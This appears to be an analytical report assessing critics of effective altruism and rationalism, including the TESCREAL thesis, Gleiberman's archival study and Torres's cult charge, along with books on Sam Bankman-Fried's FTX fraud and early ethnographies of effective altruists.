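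In *Effective obfuscation*, technology writer Molly White makes the simpler accusation that talk of an all-powerful AI, whether it kills everyone or cures every disease, distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and badly paid hidden labour. She directs this at both EA and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. White gives AI companies a plausible motive, but to show that the distraction works she would need evidence that people would otherwise have paid more attention to those harms.

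### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Torres, a philosopher, wrote a paper asking why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence. DAIR, Gebru's institute, presents this as a question about the AI industry in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The paper was not meant as a study of daily life in the rationalist community.

The acronym lists seven sets of ideas in roughly the order they appeared. The first is transhumanism, followed by extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1980s that hoped for endless expansion into space. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Cosmism is close to extropianism. The remaining letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

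Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas have people as well as themes in common. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were transhumanists before Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community and Bostrom became a leading thinker of longtermism. The paper also traces these ideas back to eugenics. Globaia, in a guide based on the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957. The biologist Julian Huxley, a leader of the British Eugenics Society, popularised it.

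*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises an argument that eugenics came in two waves. In the first, eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. In the second, they hoped to improve people directly with genetic technology, and transhumanism grew from this second wave. Gebru and Torres believe that the old prejudices about race, class and disability survived the change. They say that the people building AGI are now harming marginalised groups and concentrating power, and that they talk about "safety" to avoid accountability.

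A shared intellectual ancestor doesn't prove a shared prejudice, and a parent who wants to spare a child a disease is different from a government that sterilises people. Crary offers more recent evidence from the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future, because people there are more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that those lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally favour poorer countries, but Crary points out that he did not withdraw the reasoning. This evidence makes the charge much more serious than Huxley's job does, though it concerns one argument by one philosopher.

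Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on this history, and Yudkowsky could agree with most of it. They argue that engineers can write safety tests for a system with a defined task but not for one that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should stop trying to build the second kind.

### Does the bundle hold together?

Brennan, who later investigated the community's splinter groups, discusses this odd agreement in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone. Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. Gebru and Torres put both men in the "TESCREAL" bundle. According to Techdirt, Andreessen's allies call people like Yudkowsky "decels" and "doomers".

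Brennan does find something useful in the label. Both men assume that human minds aren't special, that AI will largely decide the future and that our descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. An outsider needs to know these shared assumptions to understand what the two men are arguing about. But what Republicans and Democrats share doesn't help predict how a Democrat will vote, and Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or settle space. Globaia similarly cautions in its guide that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

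Torres also fears what people might do for the sake of a future paradise. If trillions of lives depend on avoiding extinction, almost any harm to people alive now could seem justified. Brennan replies that philosophers have always argued about repugnant cases and that almost nobody acts on them. Rationalists have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. However, Brennan admits that rationalists are unusual in acting on philosophy at all, and that nobody can give a principled reason for stopping at one point in an argument rather than the next. Rationalists in general may be quite safe, but a few may still follow an argument too far, much as Brennan found in the splinter groups.

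Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but criticises Yudkowsky for saying that a treaty against dangerous AI might have to be backed by military strikes. Brennan's most awkward question for Torres is how else Torres would enforce a ban. Torres, the bundle's leading critic, is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the biggest practical question about AI.

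Other writers have repeated the thesis less carefully. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, recognises that rationalists disagree about AI but describes them all as awaiting a "Machine God". He also writes that EA wants money spent on threats such as asteroids rather than on saving poor people, although its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, has long paid for both.

### Mollie Gleiberman's two audiences

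Gleiberman collected far more evidence than the other critics. She was a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp when she published *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023). For four years, she read what effective altruists posted online without joining in. She saved more than 12,000 documents and based her argument on 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum and 242 from LessWrong. She also recovered deleted pages from web archives and traced grants from one organisation to another. She didn't interview members because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gives them so much advice about dealing with outsiders that she expected them to be franker in their own discussions.

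Gleiberman concludes that EA has always had two audiences. Journalists and new recruits hear about malaria nets and other proven ways of helping the poor. Committed members discuss AI, existential risk and the long-term future. Phrases such as "doing good" cover both sets of causes, so someone who joins to help the poor can move on to the other causes and feel that they are still in the same movement. She calls this a "funnel", in which the work on poverty makes the movement credible and attracts people whom leaders can then interest in AI.

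Gleiberman cites a document from 2012, the year EA formally launched, in which MacAskill wrote that new members usually arrive caring about the poor or about animals, and that later they "hear, take seriously, and often are convinced by" the case for reducing existential risk. She notes that he wrote this approvingly. The passage shows that AI and extinction were early concerns, though many journalists assumed they were late additions when MacAskill's book came out ten years later, and that a founder knew which way recruits tended to move. But MacAskill describes people hearing an argument and changing their minds, as also happens to people who join a reading group about Marx, and he doesn't say that anyone misled them.

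Yudkowsky was blunter. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* quotes him writing in 2013 that the rest of EA mattered only for getting people involved in "the actual plot", meaning existential risk. In 2015 he wrote that "xrisk cannot be the public face of EA" and that only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. These comments show that at least one influential person wanted EA to have a misleading public image. Yudkowsky didn't run EA, though, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI publicly argued for a compromise in 2016.

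The obvious objection to Gleiberman is that people don't usually publish what they are hiding, and nearly all her documents were public when she found them. Since 2016 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has listed AI among the world's most pressing problems, usually at the top, and its co-founder Benjamin Todd has complained that people wrongly think EA is only about poverty. Brennan adds that all movements advise members on how to talk to journalists and try not to put people off.

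This reply counters the idea of a secret doctrine, but it doesn't quite answer Gleiberman, who says that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight". A student who signs up at a stall about malaria hasn't read nine-year-old comments on LessWrong. Crary gives a good example of how the message differs by audience. MacAskill's popular book argues that the long-term future is *a* moral priority, whereas an academic paper he wrote with Hilary Greaves argues that it is *the* priority. Both are available to anyone, but few people who buy the book will read the paper.

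Members remember the history differently from Gleiberman. An EA Forum post, *EA 1.0 vs EA 2.0*, distinguishes a movement against poverty before 2013 from one focused on AI after 2017. In mathbabe's *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024), a former member describes reading Singer in a high-school philosophy class and says EA only later became about the long term. These accounts and Gleiberman's could both be true, because Gleiberman's early documents mostly come from leaders and enthusiasts, and an ordinary donor could easily have spent years in EA before learning of its long-term focus.

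Her best evidence of concealment comes from her correspondence with CEA. In October 2022 she asked CEA to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million, and a guesthouse for about £1.5 million. CEA asked why she wanted to know. She explained that the purchases were of public interest, but CEA didn't answer that email or her next one. She then obtained the title deeds from the public land registry.

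Torres tweeted about the abbey, and says that most effective altruists learned of it only from the tweet. If so, the purchase doesn't fit the theory of two audiences very well, because committed members, who were supposed to know what was really going on, knew no more than journalists did. It suggests instead that a few people at the top could spend a great deal without telling their own movement, which is arguably worse.

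### Transhumanism as a charity

In the working paper *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* (2023), Gleiberman calls EA a "Trojan horse" that carries transhumanism into the respectable world of aid and philanthropy.

The extropians' hostility to government embarrassed transhumanists who wanted universities to take them seriously. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and campaign for technology that was safe and fairly shared. The same year, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute asked in a fundraising appeal, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" At the time, it wanted to build a superhuman AI to cure poverty and disease. Aubrey de Grey, who wants to end ageing, argued that old age kills over 100,000 people a day, so anti-ageing research would save more lives than feeding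 the hungry. Effective altruists reason about charity in much the same way, but these arguments were made years before their movement had a name.

According to Gleiberman, transhumanists then found that fear worked better than hope. In the crucial text, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters far more than colonising space quickly, even though he calculated that colonising the nearby galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ extra human lives. If the galaxies could support people for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the possible lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, a hundredth of them, as many as would be lost in ten million years of delay.

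Gleiberman thinks this argument let transhumanists promote the technologies they wanted while appearing to be the cautious ones. She calls the tactic "inoculation", meaning that people admit a project's flaws to protect it from attack. Her documents establish the family tree very well, but they don't show that the caution was a tactic, because people who had honestly become frightened of AI would have left much the same records.

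Yudkowsky's later actions are a better test of the theory. If he had only wanted to make AI respectable, we would expect him to have welcomed it when companies began building it. Instead he has campaigned to stop them, and *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) includes a photograph of him protesting outside OpenAI. The theory better fits the people who warned about AI and then went to work building it.

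### Torres and the charge of a cult

According to the biography *Émile P. Torres*, Torres identified as a transhumanist, longtermist and effective altruist for the first decade of their career, and wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk. In 2019 a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told them that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at first, but was "basically on board" a few months later.

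Torres's criticism has grown harsher, as Becker's has. *Selling "longtermism"* (2022) focused on public relations. A year later, *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies*, in Truthdig, called EA a movement that "makes rich people feel good about being rich". In December 2025 Torres published a long newsletter article, "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why", and returned to the subject in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Torres fears that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring EA billions of dollars, and calls the company "basically an EA organization".

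Torres opens the September article with Sam Bankman-Fried. MacAskill had lunch with him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, and persuaded him to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. Torres holds the movement responsible for what followed. MacAskill did influence Bankman-Fried's choice of career, but advising someone to get rich for charity is very different from controlling him, and Bankman-Fried soon had much more power than MacAskill.

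Torres also accuses MacAskill and others of hypocrisy, saying they repeated the myth that Bankman-Fried lived modestly while he was living in a $35 million penthouse. MacAskill told *The Daily Show* that he gives away half his income, but didn't mention that wealthy backers had given him a budget of up to $10 million to promote his book. Torres got that figure from a whistleblower at one of MacAskill's public relations firms. The false picture of Bankman-Fried matters if MacAskill knew it was false. The publicity budget is less damaging because money for advertising a book isn't income, so it doesn't contradict what he said about his giving.

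Torres compares EA's leaders to televangelists, who preach one thing and live in mansions. The comparison works for Bankman-Fried. But televangelists take small donations from followers who can't afford them, while EA gets much of its money from a few billionaires, especially Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The comparison also fits Wytham Abbey poorly, since it was a conference venue owned by a charity.

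Torres's evidence about the abbey includes a quotation that is very unlikely to be about it. They present a *New Yorker* journalist's line about a "canny investment" in recruiting the next Bankman-Fried as a summary of how effective altruists justified the purchase. But the magazine printed the line in August 2022, about four months before the purchase became widely known, and it refers to spending "thousands of dollars", while the abbey cost £15 million.

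Greed, secrecy and a bad choice of hero would be good reasons to distrust a movement's leaders, but they are weak evidence of what it does to its followers. Torres's own departure is more relevant. Torres says that the Future of Life Institute pushed them out and removed their articles from its website after they turned against its ideas. An institute may stop publishing someone who rejects its aims, but deleting old work looks more like punishment. Torres has also received death threats. Brennan condemns these and points out that no thinker in the movement supports them, but that would hardly reassure someone deciding whether to speak up.

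Some effective altruists have considered the accusation themselves. The EA Forum post *Is EA a cult?* treats "cultishness" as a matter of degree. It cites the money and energy that members spend on winning converts, and concludes that EA isn't a cult in the extreme sense but that outsiders who get that impression are "not crazy".

Torres now has a financial stake in the argument too. In the September article, they ask for 97 more paying subscribers to cover the year's bills, and in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) they announce plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and invite funders to get in touch. Torres is open about this, and the organisations they criticise also depend on donations.

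### Greg Epstein and Gil Durán

Readers often group two other books with these critics, but neither is mainly about rationalists. Greg Epstein's *Tech Agnostic* (2024) treats technology in general as the world's most powerful religion. Epstein, a humanist chaplain who ministers to people who don't believe in God, doesn't use "religion" simply as an insult. According to SFist, the book only "touches on" the rationalists.

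He told The New York Times that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to "ignore their common sense about problems in the here and now" and think about a fantastical future. This is White's complaint about distraction, put in religious terms. The argument also depends on the future being fantastical. Brennan observes that in the late 1980s most of the people whom climate change would harm hadn't been born, and nobody now thinks it was cultish to worry about them.

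Durán's *The Nerd Reich*, published on 18 August 2026, is about billionaires who want to replace democracy. Durán worked in California politics for 17 years, including for Dianne Feinstein and Kamala Harris, and began the book as a newsletter. He focuses on Peter Thiel, who once helped fund Leverage Research. Durán traces Thiel's long-held belief that AI and cryptocurrency would remake the country, and the idea of the "network state", a country run like a corporation. The last chapter is called "Antichrist", after a recent preoccupation of Thiel's. Durán discussed these subjects with Benson in *It's all AI and bots and space travel* and never mentioned the rationalists.

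So Durán's evidence about Thiel isn't evidence about ordinary readers of the Sequences. The critics also draw on one another, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Durán interviewed Becker for his podcast and recommends Becker's podcast in his newsletter, The Nerd Reich. Crary cites Torres and thanks them for their help.

### Rich opponents and the question of control

Many powerful people hate EA, which is surprising if it is the ideology of the tech elite. Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. But she was writing because the Defense Department had just posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". A month earlier, in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), Shyam Sankar, an executive at the data company Palantir, had called EA's pessimists a "Leninist vanguard" and accused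 them of trying to restrict Americans' access to AI.

The critics could answer that the rich are divided over AI safety, since Moskovitz and Tallinn fund it while Andreessen and Sankar attack it. That seems right, but it would mean that the ideology serves some technologists against others, and the ideology doesn't obviously make even its donors richer. Gleiberman says that EA reflects the financial interests of funders who have invested in AI. But a long pause in AI research, which some people in the movement want, would cost those investors a lot of money.

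An idea can suit the rich perfectly without controlling the people who believe it. Employers benefit when their staff think hard work is virtuous, but the staff can still resign. Crary's sincere longtermists may be wrong about morality and useful to billionaires, and still be free to change their minds.

Dependence on funding could be a more ordinary source of control. A few funders pay for many of the jobs in EA and AI safety, so people who want to stay in the field have a reason not to offend them, even without any threat. By tracing grants, Gleiberman could show how much each organisation depends on the same donors, but she would have had to talk to people to find out whether this dependence keeps them quiet. A researcher who withheld a criticism to protect a grant, and never posted about it, would not appear in her 4,836 documents.

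## The books on Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Torres's case against effective altruism begins with Sam Bankman-Fried, and books by three journalists help readers judge that case. Michael Lewis thinks Bankman-Fried was sincere. Zeke Faux treats him as one crypto swindler among many. David Z. Morris argues that the movement's ideas led him to his crimes.

### The collapse and the conviction

FTX was an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, and by 2022 they were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day. Its largest customer was Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had started in 2017, two years before FTX. He controlled both. Judge Barrington Parker (2026), in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, describes how Alameda's net assets fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and how its lenders began to recall their loans. Bankman-Fried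 told Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, to repay them with FTX customers' money. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX couldn't pay them all, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

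Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues testified against him. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, said he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into the exchange's code that let Alameda withdraw up to $65 billion. Ellison said she had sent a lender a false balance sheet on Bankman-Fried's instructions. Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, had backdated revenue figures. The money went to investments, property, political donations and Alameda's debts.

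A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. Judge Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. In April 2026 Kaplan denied his request for a new trial, which he had written himself, and refused to let him withdraw it (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026). The appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June. That month The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026) reported that he had applied to the president for a pardon that would take effect after he had served his sentence. It would restore rights such as voting but would not get him out any sooner (White, *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that the forfeiture is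 an unconstitutionally large fine, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026).

Bankman-Fried has always said that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone eventually. Customers are on course to get their money back, though White attributes this mainly to a recovery in crypto prices and a lucky early investment in Anthropic. The appeals court held that repayment makes no difference, because he defrauded customers when he moved their money to Alameda, however sure he was that he could return it.

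### Earning to give

MacAskill's case for earning to give is that some people do more good by donating from a high salary than by working for a charity. A banker who donates $100,000 a year can pay for two charity workers. If she had worked for the charity herself, she would mostly have displaced another applicant who could have done the job nearly as well.

Bankman-Fried liked to tell a humbler version, in which he asked some animal welfare groups, while he was a student at MIT, whether they would rather have his time or his money. They chose the money because he was bad at handing out leaflets.

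The idea also changes how much risk a person should take. A man who spends his money on himself would be foolish to bet his only million on a coin toss, even at slightly favourable odds, because a second million would improve his life far less than losing the first would harm it. If he plans to spend it all on malaria nets, the second million buys almost as many nets as the first, and the bet starts to look sensible. Bankman-Fried reasoned like this on FTX's podcast in 2020. He said that each extra dollar matters less to a rich person, but that this is "a lot less true of donating" because the world's problems are so large, and he concluded that "more is always better".

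A careful donor would add that a charity also needs to know next year's budget, and that a bankrupt can't give anybody anything.

### Michael Lewis inside FTX

Lewis opens *Going Infinite* with a story about his own misjudgment. An investor friend who was thinking of exchanging shares with Bankman-Fried asked Lewis to meet him and give an opinion. The two went for a walk, and Lewis was completely won over. He told the friend to go ahead, adding, "What could possibly go wrong?" According to the Sydney Morning Herald's review, Lewis then followed Bankman-Fried for a year, during which the richest person under 30 was arrested. Lewis spent time with the staff in the Bahamas before the crash and kept visiting Bankman-Fried while he was on bail at his parents' house. The book came out in October 2023, as the trial was beginning.

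That access let Lewis describe recruitment in detail. In the autumn of 2012 MacAskill, then a 25-year-old lecturer, wrote to Bankman-Fried and asked to meet. Bankman-Fried had been posting on utilitarian message boards, but he never found out how MacAskill had heard of him. MacAskill also told small groups of Harvard students that they would work for about 80,000 hours in their lives, and suggested they judge those hours by how many lives they saved. He later told Lewis that the argument appeals to the sort of people who do physics PhDs.

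Bankman-Fried needed little persuading. He had discussed utilitarianism with his mother for years, and he told Lewis that he had never seen why other people should matter less than he did. MacAskill suggested a career plan, and Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street.

Belonging to the effective altruism movement became important when Bankman-Fried started Alameda. The idea came partly from Tara Mac Aulay, who had been running the Centre for Effective Altruism in Berkeley, where he was one of her largest donors. She had been making money by trading crypto on her laptop. He wanted to do the same with bots that made a million trades a day, but any employee of such a firm could send the coins to a private account without being identified. Lewis writes that effective altruism, unlike Wall Street, could produce the trust this required. He calls the supply of willing members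 Bankman-Fried's "secret weapon". Wang, Singh and Ellison all came to Alameda through the movement. So did much of the money, including a loan from Jaan Tallinn, though the lenders charged interest of about 50 per cent a year.

The book's most useful point about what membership does to people is that the effective altruists trusted one another because they believed none of them wanted the money for themselves. Such trust makes it easier to start a company. It also means that nobody checks the accounts carefully, which makes stealing easier for someone who thinks it would serve the shared goal.

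By 2022 the four of them lived together in a penthouse in the Bahamas. FTX had hired a psychiatrist, George Lerner, who already treated about twenty effective altruists. He told Lewis that being an effective altruist meant focusing on consequences and making personal sacrifices. Many of these patients had decided against having children because it would leave them less able to help the world. The other staff complained that there was nobody on the island to date, but the effective altruists didn't seem to mind, and their colleagues suspected them of thinking they were smarter than everyone else. Lerner is a weak source on the movement as a whole, since people who see a psychiatrist aren't a representative sample. But FTX resembled Leverage Research in that people's home, job, friends, cause and doctor all came from their employer, and in that the boss, Bankman-Fried, had dated a subordinate,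 Ellison.

Lewis often writes "the effective altruists" when he means these four people, which weakens his larger claims. He describes the movement switching from helping poor children in Africa to helping future children in other galaxies without protest, because for its members "what mattered was the math". Gleiberman's documents show that leaders had been interested in the far future from the start, and the movement's largest funder never stopped paying for work on poverty. Lewis was watching the staff of FTX's foundation, which existed mainly to fund longtermist projects.

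### The charge of leniency

Reviewers thought Lewis had been charmed by Bankman-Fried. The New York Times' *Even Michael Lewis Can’t Make a Hero Out of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) noted that Lewis usually gives readers an unsung hero to root for, but found him "unusually flummoxed by his material" here. Asterisk's *Michael Lewis's Blind Side* complained that he "is not interested in how or why people make mistakes", which is a serious fault in a book about the loss of $8 billion. Blockworks' *New Sam Bankman-Fried book ‘Going Infinite’ goes absolutely nowhere* pointed out that Lewis contradicts himself by reporting that effective altruists lent Alameda $170 million, and later that Bankman-Fried had no friends rich enough to help him start FTX.

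The trial made Lewis's book look worse. Jurors heard that FTX had used a random number generator to produce the published size of its insurance fund, which Bankman-Fried had boasted about. Lewis had finished writing before this testimony and can't be blamed for omitting it, but he did not change his mind much afterward. According to a Slashdot headline from August 2024, he was still arguing that Bankman-Fried lacked the "character of a thief".

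For this report's question, the facts Lewis gives about Bankman-Fried matter more than his verdict, and they are often damning. Lewis reports that Bankman-Fried would accept an invitation, keep recalculating whether it was worth his time, and not turn up if the answer changed. Lewis seems to find this endearing. Some readers may not, and he includes enough of these stories for them to form their own opinion. His apparent fondness for Bankman-Fried seems to have affected his account much as Laurenson's friendships affected hers of Leverage.

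### Zeke Faux among the swindlers

Faux, an investigative reporter at Bloomberg, did not share this fondness for crypto. He began *Number Go Up* to find out whether Tether, which issues digital dollars, held the real dollars it said backed them. He also travelled to Cambodia to report on compounds where gangs force captives to run online scams. Bankman-Fried is one of many people in the book, most of them disreputable.

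Even so, Bankman-Fried fooled Faux for a while. Faux interviewed him in the Bahamas in early 2022 and wrote a magazine profile in which he took Bankman-Fried's plan to give his fortune away seriously, though he also asked whether getting so rich might corrupt him. After the collapse, Faux went back to the penthouse and questioned him for hours. The book opens with Bankman-Fried promising Faux that he won't lie, which Faux tells the reader was a lie.

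Faux treats effective altruism mainly as the reason Bankman-Fried gave for wanting money, and says much less than Lewis about what the members believed or how they lived. But his book lets readers compare Bankman-Fried with Alex Mashinsky of the crypto lender Celsius and Do Kwon, who created the currency Terra. Both later pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither was an effective altruist. In an industry where customers handed billions to young companies that hardly anyone supervised, people committed fraud without being led to it by moral philosophy.

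### David Z. Morris and the charge against the ideas

Morris thinks this is too lenient toward the movement. He describes himself as a fraud investigator with a doctorate in the history of technology, and his book is *Stealing the Future: Sam Bankman-Fried, Elite Fraud, and the Cult of Techno-Utopia* (2025). *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, a draft chapter he published in his newsletter, sets out the book's central argument.

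He starts with effective altruists' wish to measure the good they do. Money is the easiest thing to count, so he thinks a movement that began with Peter Singer's writing on poverty was bound to end up telling students to get rich. The advice suited Bankman-Fried, who had great ambition, no sense of direction and one real talent, working out odds. It made a virtue of an interest in money that might have embarrassed him. Nobody asked why Bankman-Fried, rather than an elected government, should collect and hand out so much of it.

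Morris compares the effective altruist to an investor with a diversified portfolio, who never has to feel responsible for any single result. He also dwells on the word "leverage", which effective altruists use for getting a large effect from a small effort and traders use for betting with borrowed money. He argues that Bankman-Fried combined the two by borrowing from the present to do good in the future. When customers wanted their money back, Morris writes, they were making "the world's biggest margin call". A margin call is a lender's demand that a trader put up more cash to cover a losing bet. In Morris's view, Bankman-Fried was no longer earning to give, because "he Gave money he hadn't Earned".

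There is evidence for that claim. Peter Easton, an accounting professor, testified that FTX consistently paid for its philanthropy partly or wholly with customers' money. Morris counts $36.5 million in gifts by mid-2022 to organisations that existed to build up effective altruism, several of them led by MacAskill. CFAR, the rationalists' training centre, received another $5 million.

These figures show that the movement benefited. They are weaker evidence about motive, because $36.5 million is less than half of one per cent of what customers lost. Bankman-Fried's giving went beyond that sum. Lewis reports that FTX's foundation gave $30 million in 2021 and was on course to give $300 million in 2022, but even $300 million is under 4 per cent of the $8 billion. Morris could reply that Bankman-Fried was still building his fortune and meant to give most of it later. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's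 *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023) reports that he signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by the very rich to give away at least half their wealth, about six months before the crash, but signing it didn't require him to give anything at the time.

The comparison with a margin call also assumes what Morris needs to prove. Unlike a lender to a trader, FTX's customers had not agreed to the risk. A theory of the fraud has to explain the step from borrowing money to taking it.

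His evidence for the word "cult" in his subtitle is weaker. He says CFAR has "cultish elements" because it charges $3,900 for four intensive days in reportedly spartan rooms, and he compares this to est, a Bay Area self-improvement course of the 1970s. Many business seminars cost more and are no more comfortable. Participants go home after four days, and the chapter doesn't connect the workshops to what happened at FTX.

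### Ordinary fraud, appetite for risk or bad management

One rival explanation is that Bankman-Fried was an ordinary fraudster with an unusually good cover story. The spending on property and celebrity endorsements fits this, and Singh testified that he often objected to such spending. Just after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a game of saying the right things to be liked.

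His behaviour before he was famous is harder to reconcile with the view that he only wanted to look generous. According to Lewis, Alameda made about $30 million in 2018. Its investors took half, staff, severance pay and other expenses used up another $10 million, and after taxes the company gave $1.5 million to effective altruist causes. At the time it risked going broke and was paying 50 per cent interest on its loans, so each dollar it gave away instead of repaying debt cost it another fifty cents a year. He could have looked generous for far less. He probably believed in the cause, even if he also enjoyed living in a penthouse.

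Bankman-Fried blames bad management. He told the jury that his biggest mistake "by far" was having no risk management team. Nobody at FTX was in a position to stop him, which helps explain how the shortfall got so large, but the lack of a risk team doesn't explain the secret privileges in the code or the false balance sheet sent to a lender. Can Sun, FTX's lawyer, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him to come up with legal justifications for the missing money, and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts didn't support any. Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied on the witness stand, so his explanation deserves little weight.

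His attitude to risk explains more. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would keep playing. Each round multiplies the average outcome by 1.02, so after ten rounds the average is about 1.2 worlds. But the chance that any world is left is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840. The whole average comes from that one case, in which there are 1,024 worlds. Anyone who judges bets only by their average will keep accepting this one until he loses everything, which is roughly what Bankman-Fried did with other people's savings.

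Some of this supports Morris's view, because earning to give supplies the reason for caring only about the average. His best evidence is Ellison's testimony. She said that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules against lying and stealing had no place in that view, and that working for him made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". Here a belief plainly helped someone commit a crime, but it was Bankman-Fried's own version of the belief. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the crash, MacAskill had warned against doing harm for the sake of a better outcome. Many people have also earned to give without stealing from anyone.

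### The walkout at Alameda

The best test of Morris's theory came four years before the crash, when a group of effective altruists fell out over how Bankman-Fried ran Alameda. DL News, a crypto news site, reports that Mac Aulay was among the first to raise concerns about him. Falltide's *Affected Altruism* quotes her saying that he "did zero management", missed meetings and fell asleep at his desk surrounded by old food. Other managers were more worried about the trading. They thought it was insane to continue while so much could go wrong, but he insisted on it because the easy profits wouldn't last.

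They tried to remove Bankman-Fried and couldn't, because he controlled the company. Some told its investors that he was only pretending to be an effective altruist, which Lewis presents as the cruellest thing they could think of. On 9 April 2018 the entire management team left, along with about half the staff, and took between $1 million and $2 million in severance pay. They left over what Mac Aulay called "one hundred small things" rather than any single offence.

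The people who walked out held the same beliefs as Bankman-Fried. Ben West, one of the managers, told Lewis that the stakes felt high because the money "would have otherwise gone into solving the world's problems". Altruism made West cautious, while Bankman-Fried took it as a reason to bet more. If the ideology by itself led to recklessness, it should have affected West too. This supports the explanation that Bankman-Fried had an appetite for risk and used the ideology as an excuse to indulge it. Being cautious about him didn't make anyone a good judge of crypto in general, though. Mac Aulay's next firm lost millions when Celsius collapsed.

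The walkout is reassuring about how much control the movement has over members who dissent, since leaving a controlling group is seldom so easy. The staff who walked out had criticised Bankman-Fried, a rising figure in the movement, to his face and to his backers. They left together and were paid to go. They also kept their place among effective altruists, and West later worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

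The movement's response to the warning is much less reassuring. Word of the split spread, but then Alameda and FTX made a fortune, and some of those who had doubted Bankman-Fried wondered whether he was merely rude and stubborn in a way that suits a businessman. MacAskill went on to advise FTX's foundation. Members were free to object, but their objections changed very little once Bankman-Fried had billions to give away.

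The walkout also removed most of the people inclined to argue. Bankman-Fried wrote that he had made effective altruists trust one another less and that his effect on the world so far had probably been negative. Afterwards he hired fewer of them. Wang, Singh and later Ellison stayed closest to him. Singh testified that he wanted to resign once he understood that he was taking part in something "heinously criminal", but he stayed. He had already signed blank cheques that were used to disguise customers' money as his own political donations. Most of the staff didn't object because they didn't know what was happening. In a secretly recorded meeting in the last days, Ellison told Alameda's employees where the money for its lenders had come from. When one of them asked who had decided that, she said it was Sam.

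## Ethnographies of effective altruists

Most effective altruists are students, donors and junior staff who never met Bankman-Fried, and a few anthropologists have tried to find out how they live with the movement's demands. These researchers have produced little so far, mainly two student dissertations, an unfinished doctorate and one substantial journal article based mostly on interviews. They ask how people come to hold the movement's beliefs and how those beliefs affect ordinary decisions about money and work. They don't try to decide whether effective altruism is a cult.

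### What members hoped to learn

Holly Elmore, an effective altruist, asked for research of this kind in *I want an ethnography of EA* (2019), a post on the EA Forum. She thought many of the members' big disagreements were no longer about facts. If one person finds a catastrophe easy to imagine and another doesn't, they can argue forever without either changing their mind. Longtermism had made this worse, she thought, because nobody can check its predictions for a long time. Elmore wanted an outsider to ignore whether EA's beliefs were true and describe what each belief did for the people who held it. She particularly wanted to know which beliefs had "the greatest reason to persist without being true".

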